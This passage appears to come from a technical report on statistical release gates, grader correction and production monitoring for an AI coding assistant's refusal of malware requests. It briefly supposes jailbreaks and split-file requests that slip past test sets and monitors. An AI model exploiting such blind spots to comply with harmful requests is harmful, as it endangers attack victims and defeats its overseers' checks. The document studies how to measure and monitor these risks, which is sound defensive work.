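The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a limit of 1%, a developer needs *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 clean trials. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

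The zero-failure rule needs the fewest trials but rejects many good versions. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.45% would get through 299 requests without a failure only 26% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and still support a 1% limit. The developer needs 473 trials to allow one failure, 628 to allow two and 773 to allow three.

These figures come from the exact binomial bound. For *x* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the true failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. For 9 failures in 2,000 trials, the bound is 0.78%, so the result supports the claim that the true rate is below 1%. With 12 failures the bound is 0.97%, and with 13 it is 1.03%. A gate that tests 2,000 requests can therefore pass a version with at most 12 failures, although 19 would still give a measured rate below 1%.

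The common shortcut is a normal approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate. For 9 failures in 2,000 requests, it gives an upper bound of 0.70%, which is too optimistic. With no failures it breaks down, because the estimated standard error is zero and so is the bound. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones. When failures are rare, their number matters as much as the number of questions, so a release gate should use the exact bound even with 2,000 requests.

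The exact bound also weakens an earlier step in the coding assistant's argument. The formalised version allowed a failure rate of 0.6% on the test set and another 0.4 points for the difference between test requests and real ones. But if the developer treats the 2,000 test requests as a sample from a larger population of similar requests, the upper bound is 0.78%, which leaves only 0.22 points for the difference. To keep the original split, there could be at most 6 failures in the 2,000 requests.

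### Is the new version worse than the old one?

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least a set margin, and allows its release only if the data make that implausible. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses such a test to check whether an image or text classifier is likely to be less accurate on a user's data than on its original test data.

The developer has to choose the margin before the test. In drug trials, a new treatment often counts as non-inferior if it preserves at least half of the existing treatment's benefit, according to *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025). That rule would be too lax for the coding assistant. Its filter cuts compliance with harmful requests from about 3% to 0.45%, so preserving half of that benefit would allow a rate of about 1.7%, which is above the 1% limit.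 It is better to base the margin on how much extra harm it would allow. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow up to 5 extra compliances per 1,000 harmful requests, for a rate of 0.95%, just under the limit.

For two separate samples of *n* requests, the usual approximation is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *m*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected failure rates and *m* is the margin. The constant *z*₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin. The constant *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a version that is no worse at all. If both versions fail 0.8% of the time and the margin is 0.5 points,

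*n* = 6.18 × 0.015872 / 0.000025 ≈ 3,900 requests per version.

With only 2,000 requests per version, power drops to about 55%, so the gate would hold back nearly half of the versions that had not changed. Halving the margin would quadruple the required sample to about 15,700.

### Comparing answers to the same requests

The developer can use many fewer requests by sending the same ones to both versions. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and pairing removes the variation caused by giving each version a different mix. Only the requests on which the versions disagree then provide evidence about a change.

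Let *b* be the share of requests on which only the new version fails, and *c* the share on which only the old one fails. The change in the failure rate is *b* − *c*. For versions with equal failure rates, the sample size becomes

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*b* + *c*) / *m*²

If each version again fails on 0.8% of requests, and half of those failures are on the same requests, then *b* and *c* are each 0.4% and the developer needs about 2,000 requests instead of 3,900. If three quarters of the failures are shared, about 1,000 requests are enough.

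In the earlier example, the new version failed on 13 requests. Suppose the old version also failed on 7 of these, so that 6 failures are unique to the new version, and that 2 other requests defeated only the old one. The increase is 4 failures in 2,000 requests, or 0.2 points. Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% upper bound on the increase of 0.58 points, which exceeds the margin. Accounting for it lowers the bound to 0.43 points under a normal approximation. Eight disagreements are few for that approximation, and a score interval, which is more accurate with small counts, gives 0.49 points. This version therefore narrowly passes the comparison, but it fails the separate test against the 1% limit because the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.03%.

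*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models compressed to run faster. Its test, a version of McNemar's 1947 test, counts how many disagreements between the two models went against the new one. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B with an identical command on a suite of 25,282 questions changed 1.3% of the scores. One compressed version changed 8.7% of the scores with no detectable loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, which the test flagged with a p-value below 0.0001. Because the two versions changed nearly the same number of scores, a gate that limited that number could not have distinguished the harmless change from the harmful one.

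This test also starts by assuming no degradation, so a developer who wants to show non-inferiority has to use the paired bound instead.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change between versions. They ran the original model ten times and removed the questions it always or never got right. This nearly halved one of their test sets, but in one comparison it also discarded about 14% of the real changes. Dropping questions is riskier in a safety test, because a new version may fail on requests that the old one always refused. The test against a fixed limit must include those requests anyway.

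### Repeated answers and related requests

An assistant may answer the same request differently each time, so its scores vary with the answers as well as with the choice of requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of variation across many models and benchmarks. In paired comparisons, variation between answers was typically larger, so averaging several answers to each question makes differences between models considerably easier to detect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points for a standard test to detect the difference. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

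Sampling more answers per question can reduce the variance only so far. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer to two reduces the variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Five answers to each of 2,000 requests are also not 10,000 independent trials, so if the developer set *n* to 10,000 in the 3/*n* rule, the bound would be far too low.

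Related requests cause the same problem. If the 2,000 requests are really 400 scenarios with five wordings each, an assistant that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

where *k* is the number of requests in each group and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 2,000 requests are worth about 667. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. After he allowed for the grouping, the standard error was three times larger.

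*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, to account for correlation between results for the same question. Resampling doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because every resample also has none. The developer could then count each scenario as a single trial that fails if any wording fails. With no failures in 400 scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 independent requests.

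### Correcting for the grader

All these calculations assume that the grader's verdicts are right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the rate a grader reports and the true rate. For failures, it is

reported rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *s* is the share of real compliances that the grader catches and *f* is the share of refusals that it wrongly flags. Rearranging gives a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

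true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*f* is hard to measure precisely enough when failures are rare. Suppose the 300 human-judged answers that support the claim about the grader are half compliances and half refusals. The grader catches 135 of the 150 compliances and wrongly flags 1 of the 150 refusals, so *s* is 90% and *f* is 0.67%. At that rate, even an assistant that refused everything would get about 13 flags in 2,000 requests. The grader flagged only 9, so the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. The true *f* must be lower than 0.67%, but 150 refusals are too few to show how much lower.

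Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into the release threshold. They first convert the limit *L* into the rate that the grader would report at that limit, *L*′ = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*L*. They then lower it to allow for chance:

threshold = *L*′ − 1.645 × √[ *L*′(1 − *L*′)/*n* + *L*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *L*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ ]

Here *n* is the number of requests in the main test, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of human-labelled compliances and refusals. The last two terms account for errors in *s* and *f*. With the figures above, the threshold is 0.385%, which allows at most 7 flags in 2,000 requests. About 85% of the variance comes from the single wrongly flagged refusal. Feng and colleagues prove that using a grader beats relying on the human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. They also find a large gap between their method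 and an ideal one in which *s* and *f* are known exactly.

When failures are rare, a simpler option is to have people read every answer the grader flags. This removes the false flags and leaves only the missed compliances. With 135 caught out of 150, the 97.5% lower bound on *s* is 84%. If people confirm all 9 flags, the 97.5% upper bound on the rate of detectable failures is 0.85%. (Using 97.5% for each bound keeps the combined risk of error at 5%.) The bound on the true rate is then 0.85 / 0.84 ≈ 1.01%. The assistant's 9 failures are therefore now too many to show that it meets the 1% limit, though 8 would be few enough.

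A comparison between versions is less sensitive to grader errors if the grader errs at the same rates on both. False flags then mostly cancel out, and a grader that misses 10% of compliances makes an increase look about 10% smaller than it is. An edit that changes how the assistant writes, such as the line about complete code, could make the error rates differ between versions.

The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. A bigger sample makes the problem worse, because the reported interval narrows while the result still depends on one grader and one set of instructions. The remedy is to average over several graders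 and wordings.

### Many tests at once

A developer usually tests more than malware. Suppose the gate covers 40 kinds of behaviour, with a separate test for each that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

so the gate would hold back almost every harmless update. The usual answer is to make each test stricter. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, offers two such corrections and applies them to every comparison, not just the ones a user chooses to report.

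Correcting for the number of tests is appropriate for alarms but not for release decisions. In the simulation by Zhang et al., the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful version in 93% of trials with one category. With 32 categories, this rose to 99.7%, partly because of the correction. A non-inferiority gate doesn't need the correction if a version must pass every test. An unacceptable version violates at least one of the 40 conditions, so it can be released only if it wrongly passes the test for that condition, which has a probability of at most 5%.

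Requiring 40 passes makes it harder for a good version to be released. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a version that has not got worse anywhere passes all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses for product changes, which raises the power of the non-inferiority tests and leaves their significance level unchanged. Keeping overall power at 80% requires 99.5% power in each of the 40 tests, which increases the unpaired sample for each kind of behaviour from 3,900 requests per version to about 11,300. A developer who can't collect that many requests could combine closely related behaviours or accept wider margins for the less serious ones.

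Spotify also checks whether the experiment ran properly, for example whether users were split between the two groups in the intended proportions. Similarly, the coding assistant's gate has to check for missing answers.

### Looking early and trying again

The 5% error rate applies to a single test whose size the team fixed in advance. A version with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing under the 299-request rule. If the team draws 299 new requests after each failed test and tries up to five times, the chance that the version passes rises to 23%.

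Trying many versions has the same effect. Zhang and his co-authors simulated a developer who had 100 harmful candidates, such as 100 drafts of a system prompt, and released any that passed a test at the 5% level. The developer released at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The developer can also choose the best candidate on development data, then test only that one on fresh requests.

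Checking results as they arrive also inflates the error rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only at a sample size chosen beforehand. If the team stops as soon as the result looks good, the guarantee may fail. Sequential tests account for early stopping, so the team can check the results after every answer.

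A sequential test for the coding assistant could compare the 1% limit with a hoped-for rate of 0.3%. The evidence score starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007, because a refusal is slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each compliance multiplies it by 0.003/0.01, or 0.3. The gate passes the version if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this kind of test is equivalent to Wald's sequential probability ratio test without its rule for stopping early in favour of the starting assumption.

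A run with no failures passes after 426 requests, and each failure adds about 172. By 2,000 requests the test allows 9 failures, whereas a fixed-size test allows 12, but the team can stop early when results are good. If 0.3% is a poor guess, the test takes longer but is no less safe. Hsu and Shekhar also tried to use fewer questions by selecting the most informative ones based on earlier models' results, but choosing at random sometimes worked better.

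### Small declines that add up

Successive releases can get steadily worse even when each comparison is sound. Suppose every release of the coding assistant is 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before. With 3,900 requests per version and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, each has roughly a 60% chance of passing. After ten releases, the failure rate has risen from 0.45% to 1.45%. A release would probably fail the 1% limit eventually, but many behaviours have no agreed limit. For example, if the developer only checks that the assistant writes no more insecure code than the previous version, the amount of insecure code can keep rising in this way.

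Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it in diagnostic software. Each proposed update worsened either sensitivity or specificity by half the margin and improved the other by a quarter of the margin, alternating between the two. Under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version kept the decline under control.

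Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness, because later versions can lose everything gained since the original and still be approved. This policy performed worst in a second simulation, where the updates improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The safer policies approved nearly as many good updates in these simulations, but they assume that the patient population stays the same.

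Zhang and his co-authors suggest either comparing every release with a fixed reference or limiting the total decline allowed. They also note that the risk of error accumulates. If a developer tested fifty versions in a year, all of them unacceptable, and each had a 5% chance of passing, two or three could be released. A developer who wants to keep the risk for the whole year to 5% has to divide that 5% among the releases, which makes each test stricter.

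### A complete gate for the coding assistant

With 2,000 requests and people checking every flag, a version could pass with at most 8 confirmed failures. A version with a true failure rate of 0.45% would exceed that limit about four times in ten, so the developer doubles the test to 4,000 unrelated requests, one per scenario.

The developer sends the same requests to the new version, the last release and a reference version. The reference is the best earlier release, and the developer replaces it only when a later version has proved better. All three run at their released settings, and the same grader checks their answers. People then read every flagged answer without knowing which version wrote it. The bounds below are at the 97.5% level, and the pass conditions allow for a grader that may catch only 84% of compliances.

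| Check | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, limit 1% | 22 or fewer confirmed failures | 54 or more |
| Change since the last release, margin 0.5 points | Upper bound below 0.5 | Lower bound above 0.5 |
| Change since the reference version, margin 0.5 points | Upper bound below 0.5 | Lower bound above 0.5 |

The gate allows the release of a version that passes all three checks and blocks one that meets any block condition. Any other version goes to human review, and the last release stays in service during the review. If answers are missing or the settings differ, the run is invalid and the team must repeat it before anyone sees the scores.

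Suppose the last release had 18 confirmed failures in 4,000, and three candidates arrive.

- The first has 62, the same rate as the edit about complete code. The gate blocks it.
- The second has 20. Of these, 14 are on requests that also defeated the last release, so 6 are new and 4 old failures have gone. The increase is 0.05 points, with an upper bound of 0.24 after the allowance for missed compliances. If the comparison with the reference version is similar, the gate passes it.
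- The third has 30. Its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.3%, so the gate sends it to review.

The reviewer of the third candidate can reject it, ask for changes, or order another test on new requests, but cannot rerun the same 4,000 requests until the count drops. If the developer wants to allow second attempts, it has to divide the 5% error between the first and second attempts beforehand, which makes the first attempt harder to pass too.

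A version with a true rate of 0.45% now meets the first condition more than nine times in ten. With too little data, a strict gate may never approve a new version. Zhang and his co-authors tested their gate on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, using about 36 test images for each digit. Further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the gate kept the old network in all five runs. They have not yet shown that the gate can certify an upgrade to a large language model on a realistic budget.

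Before relying on the gate, the developer should test it on cases where the correct result is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance. Its method builds on earlier work that also included changes with a known effect. The coding assistant's developer could submit the current release as if it were new, then a copy with the filter loosened. The gate should nearly always pass the first and never pass the second.

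### Requests that the test leaves out

All of these bounds apply to requests like those in the test. Suppose 10% of the harmful requests that users really send are of a kind that the test set lacks, such as requests split across several files, and the assistant complies with 15% of them. If it complies with 0.45% of the rest, its overall rate is

0.9 × 0.45% + 0.1 × 15% ≈ 1.9%

which is nearly twice the limit. Increasing the test from 4,000 requests to 4 million would only measure the 0.45% more precisely.

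Attackers make the problem worse because they don't send a random sample. Someone who discovers that split requests work will send only those, and then the rate that matters is 15%. The comparison between versions has the same limitation, because two versions can give identical answers to all 4,000 test requests and still differ on requests the test leaves out.

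## Production monitoring as safety evidence

Production monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a system in use. It gives a developer the most direct evidence of what users send, including requests that the test set left out, and of how the assistant responds. But engineers developed most of its methods to keep services working, so a safety case has to state which claims each method can support.

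### Where the practices came from

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) set out 28 tests for machine-learning systems at Google, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for running it automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so good data checks can't make up for poor monitoring. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of them had implemented. One team ran a global service with no way of noticing bad predictions confined to one country.

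More recent figures are also uneven. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 77% monitored their systems in production. Automated monitoring was the most common method (47% of all respondents), while 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback. The researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn, and about a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan, so the figures may not describe large AI developers.

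*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had AI agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. These teams use monitoring partly in place of the fixed tests it is supposed to supplement.

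Apart from tests for privacy and fairness, the Google list covers whether a system works, not whether it is safe. The coding assistant could be online 99.99% of the time and answer within two seconds while complying with every request for malware. A user who wanted malware and got it might even leave a good rating. During an outage, the service has failed, but the assistant can't help anyone attack anything. Figures for uptime, speed and satisfaction are therefore almost no evidence about whether the assistant refuses harmful requests.

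The table gives a safety claim that each standard practice could support for the coding assistant.

| Practice | Claim it can support | Assumption behind the claim | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Every answer in the log has a filter verdict | The log is complete | The verdicts are correct |
| Shadow running | On current traffic, the new version complies no more often than the old one | Users would send the new version the same requests | People will use the new version's answers safely |
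| Release to a small share of users | Harm is rarer than a stated rate among those users | They resemble everyone else, and the developer knows what share of harm it detects | Harm too rare for the sample does not happen |
| Drift detection | Requests still resemble those in the last traffic review | The monitor measures the features that matter | The assistant is causing no harm |
| Alerts | An engineer hears within minutes when a measured rate passes its limit | The measured rate follows the real one | No alert means no harm |
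| Rollback | The developer can withdraw a bad version within an hour | Someone notices the problem, and the old version is safe | Withdrawal undoes the harm already done |

### Checking data and running in the shadows

Data validation compares each record with a schema, a list of rules that valid data must follow. One example rule from Breck and colleagues is that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. A useful rule for the coding assistant is that every logged answer must have a verdict from the output filter. If the log holds 100,000 answers but only 99,000 verdicts, up to 1,000 answers may have bypassed the filter. That would cast doubt on the claim that every answer passes through the filter (G5), even though the developer has a proof about the server code.

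A second rule could require the fingerprints of the live model, prompt and filter to match those in the evidence record. The Google teams faced another kind of mismatch, training/serving skew, in which a program calculates the same input differently in training and in live use. Breck and colleagues considered the test for this skew perhaps the most important of their 28, but it was the one the teams implemented least.

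In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests while users see only the current version's answers. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that it exposes the model to the real mix of cases, equipment and working practices, which older data may not capture.

At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers ran a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The trial covered 1,052 admissions over six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual stays. A trial of this size is better suited to measuring common errors than rare ones. If a serious error never occurred in 1,052 independent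 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 350, by the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures.

Shadow running has also supplied evidence for a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system that ran on chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) without showing its results to clinicians. The findings helped the team prepare a safety case under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation introduces health software. Because clinicians did not see the results, the trial avoided the risk that they would trust the software too readily, but it could not measure that risk.

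Comparing the two versions is harder for the coding assistant because its conversations have several turns. After the first answer, each message from the user responds to what the current version wrote, not to what the shadow version wrote, so a fair comparison may have to stop at the first turn. The developer also has to run the shadow version's code tool in a sandbox, or both versions could change the same user's files.

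### Releasing to 1% of users

In a staged release, often called a canary release, the developer gives the new version to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Breck and colleagues recommend it partly because it catches models that the live servers can't load. A fault like that appears almost at once, whereas a rare harm may take weeks to appear.

Suppose one coding session in 450 contains a harmful request, and the assistant complies with 0.45% of these. About one session in 100,000 then ends with working malware. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* sessions is

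1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If 1 in 100,000 sessions is harmful, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999) for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful session. If the product has 2 million sessions a day and 1% of them use the new version, that version gets 20,000 sessions a day and reaches 300,000 in 15 days. A release that stays at 1% for a single day has an 18% chance of including a harmful session.

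The developer also has to notice the event. If a detector catches a share *r* of harmful sessions, the rate of detected events is *r*/100,000, and the number of sessions needed is about 300,000/*r*.

| Share of harmful sessions detected | Sessions for a 95% chance of detecting one | Days at 20,000 a day | Harmful sessions in that time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Half | 600,000 | 30 | 6 |
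| One in ten | 3 million | 150 | 30 |

If the developer stops at 300,000 sessions with a detector that catches half of events, the chance of detecting an event falls from 95% to 78%. If the detector finds nothing, the result supports only an upper limit of 1 in 50,000 sessions on the event rate. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of *r*, the share of events the detector catches.

Detecting one event also doesn't show that the new version is worse. In 300,000 sessions, a version with twice the rate of harmful sessions would average 6 of them instead of 3. However, an unchanged version would produce 6 or more about 8% of the time, and the worse version would produce 3 or fewer about 15% of the time.

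Releasing to more users gives an answer sooner, but it also exposes more people while engineers respond. If they need three days to find and fix the problem, a release to 1% of users causes an average of 0.6 further harmful sessions in that time, compared with 60 at full release. This is the stronger argument for starting small when a harm is rare, since detecting it takes the same number of sessions at any release size.

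The calculation assumes that the early users resemble everyone else. Volunteers may be more skilled or more careful than most users, so the developer should choose accounts at random. Even then, if a single criminal group with one account sends most of the malware requests, a random 1% of accounts has a 99% chance of not including that group. A staged release is also unsuitable for testing whether a model could cause a catastrophe, because the developer learns about the harm only after it has happened.

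### Late and missing reports

Calculating a harm rate requires a count of harmful events, and that count is often incomplete. Breck and colleagues noted that engineers can't always learn the correct answer, even shortly after a model makes a prediction. In one case study by Pan and colleagues, an agent that handles insurance approvals got feedback from financial losses and delayed approvals.

Delays in discovering harm make new versions look safer than they are. Suppose the old and new versions of the coding assistant each cause 10 harmful sessions per million. Two of these are discovered within a week, six more within two months, and two never. If the developer compares the new version's record after a week with the old version's full record, it will find 2 cases for the new version and 8 for the old. For both versions, it should instead count only cases discovered within seven days of the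 session, which makes the comparison fair, although both counts miss most of the harm.

Some events are never counted. Someone who asked for malware will not report receiving it, and the victim of an attack seldom knows which tool wrote the code. Users mostly complain about failures that annoy them, such as code that doesn't run.

The developer's actions can also distort the harm rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, lists outcomes that arrive late, never arrive or disappear because somebody took corrective action. For example, if the developer suspends accounts that ask for malware, the rate falls even though the assistant is just as likely to comply with such a request.

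Random review helps with common failures. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues send experts the answers that a judge model is unsure about, along with a random sample of the rest. Random sampling rarely catches a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions. If the detector misses half of the harmful sessions, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions has about a 0.5% chance of including one. A better way to estimate *r* is to send known harmful requests through the live system from test accounts and count how many the detector flags. The estimate will be too high if real attackers disguise their requests better than the testers do.

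### Why drift is not harm

Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with an earlier reference sample and raises an alarm when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At the start of a university term, the coding assistant might get thousands of extra homework questions. The monitor would correctly detect a change, though the assistant may be refusing malware requests as reliably as before.

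In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) distinguished change from harm in an experiment on two chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. A monitor that examined the numbers each model computes just before its final step raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while one that examined the outputs did so in 52%.

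Badea and colleagues then changed the classifiers' internal numbers in a way that mathematically could not affect any output. The internal monitor still raised an alarm all six times. Its signals also predicted one kind of harm, worsening probability estimates, no better than a simple average from other conditions. Three output-based signals did better. An internal signal ranked best for some other measures of harm, so a developer has to decide which harm matters before choosing a monitor. Both classifiers had failed the researchers' own quality threshold, and the image changes were artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to hospitals.

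In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three hospital sites in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector picked up the first wave after some delay, while a standard measure of a classifier's accuracy across 14 conditions stayed fairly stable. This stability is only partly reassuring because, as Kore and colleagues warn, a classifier may label a new disease as normal, and an average over known conditions could hide the error.

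The detectors' sensitivity also varied widely. In simulations, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered one detector, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. The same detector never found an increase in the share of male patients in samples of 500 images, and in samples of 4,000 it did so only when the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Harm can also occur without drift in the requests. Suppose attackers discover a jailbreak and use it successfully in 20 of the 2 million daily sessions. That would double the number of harmful sessions, but 20 requests are too few to change the overall distribution. If an engineer loosens the output filter, compliance rises while the requests stay the same. The meaning of a request can change as well. Code that probes a program may be harmless until someone publishes a flaw in that program. Engineers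 call this concept drift, because the correct answer to the same input has changed. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitored it.

Drift detection is still useful for finding stale evidence. Kore and colleagues recommend it as a trigger for re-evaluation when correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain. For the coding assistant, a drift alarm could mark the review of user traffic (G3) as suspect before its expiry date. This partly covers the case where the users change but no file does, which fingerprints cannot detect.

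### Alerts and rollback

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one session in 1,000. After a full release, reviewers would get about 2,000 false flags a day and 10 real ones, or roughly one real flag in 200. A stricter threshold would reduce the workload but miss more malware. Respondents to the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues complained about noisy alerts and the work of setting thresholds. About 40% needed at least three days, and sometimes more than a week, to find and fix a problem. The safety case should therefore use measured response times, including those on nights and weekends, rather than the time the software takes to send an alert.

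Rollback returns users to an earlier version. Breck and colleagues advise teams to practise it under normal conditions, because they will otherwise do it for the first time in an emergency. The coding assistant's developer has to restore the model, prompt, filter and tools together, because restoring only the model could create a combination that nobody has tested. The pipeline should also check that the old version's evidence is still current, since a jailbreak published last week may work on both versions. A developer that rents its model may also find that the supplier has withdrawn the old one.

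### Connecting monitoring to the safety case

Most of these practices end with a dashboard or a message to an engineer and leave the safety case unchanged. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, proposes *AssuranceOps* to connect monitoring and the safety case through a two-way exchange of information. The machine-learning pipeline sends test results, monitoring data and reports of changes to the assurance case. The assurance case supplies the pipeline with expectations about how the system should behave, including which conditions to test and what to monitor. New evidence, a change to the system or a newly detected problem starts a review of the affected claims.

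DNV's example is a ship that uses a vision model to detect obstacles. The main claim is that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. This claim depends on two others, that the vision model copes with fog and that the navigation system remains robust in it. If the operator adds a foggy port to the ship's route, that should trigger a review, which might call for new images and simulations before the ship sails there. Similarly, if 5% of the coding assistant's requests began to arrive in Portuguese, the pipeline would mark G3 as suspect. The safety case would then need a Portuguese test set and a separate compliance rate for each language.

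DNV's method is close to the dynamic safety cases that Denney, Pai and Habli described in 2015, with machine-learning pipelines as the source of events. DNV expects it to avoid costly recertification by limiting reviews to the affected parts. DNV reports no trial that measures this and has a commercial interest in the idea, which builds on its own recommended practice for AI assurance. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, advertises a similar service in *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*. The service generates monitors from the assumptions in a formal safety argument and feeds their output back into the argument. That should keep engineers from monitoring whatever is easiest to measure, but Fraunhofer IKS publishes no results for the service either.

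### Evidence from the field

There is also little evidence on monitoring itself. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 presented a method or tool. Forty-five of these included no formal evaluation, 24 described offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims came from vendors' websites, which may instead cite the number of customers or predictions. The evaluations mainly measured accuracy, speed and data quality, and seldom measured the effect on people. None of the sources monitored a whole system, from incoming data to the consequences of its outputs.

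Published evidence on how regulated medical software performs after approval is patchy, even though regulators can require manufacturers to follow up their products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked for peer-reviewed evidence on AI products that analyse images of the eye. It found post-market evidence for LumineticsCore but none for EyeArt or Verily's ARDA, although researchers had tested both in prospective studies in several countries. Manufacturers may hold monitoring data that they haven't published. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI after deployment, found many recommendations about who should own a model, report its problems and decide when to retire it, but little direct evidence of how organisations do this in routine practice.

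## Combining test results into a verdict on a claim

The coding assistant's pipeline now holds test scores, a red team's report, a proof about the output filter, a review of user traffic and alerts from live monitoring. The release gate needs one status for the top claim, so some rule has to combine these results, and the choice of rule can change the verdict more than the results do.

### Simple rules and what they assume

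The simplest rule is that everything must pass:

top claim holds = G2 and G3 and G4 and G5 and G6

Requiring all five sub-claims to pass is easy to audit, and one failure stops a release. The rule assumes that the five sub-claims together are enough to establish the top claim, and that a pass means a sub-claim is true. If each sub-claim has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77% when they are independent and can be as low as 75% when they are not. The pipeline would report the same pass if each sub-claim were nearly certain.

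A worst-value rule gives the parent claim the lowest value among its sub-claims, min(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ). Murphy and colleagues use this rule for their "reuse", "recheck" and "revise" labels, where it works well. Applying it to percentages means assuming that anything that would make a stronger sub-claim fail would also make the weakest one fail.

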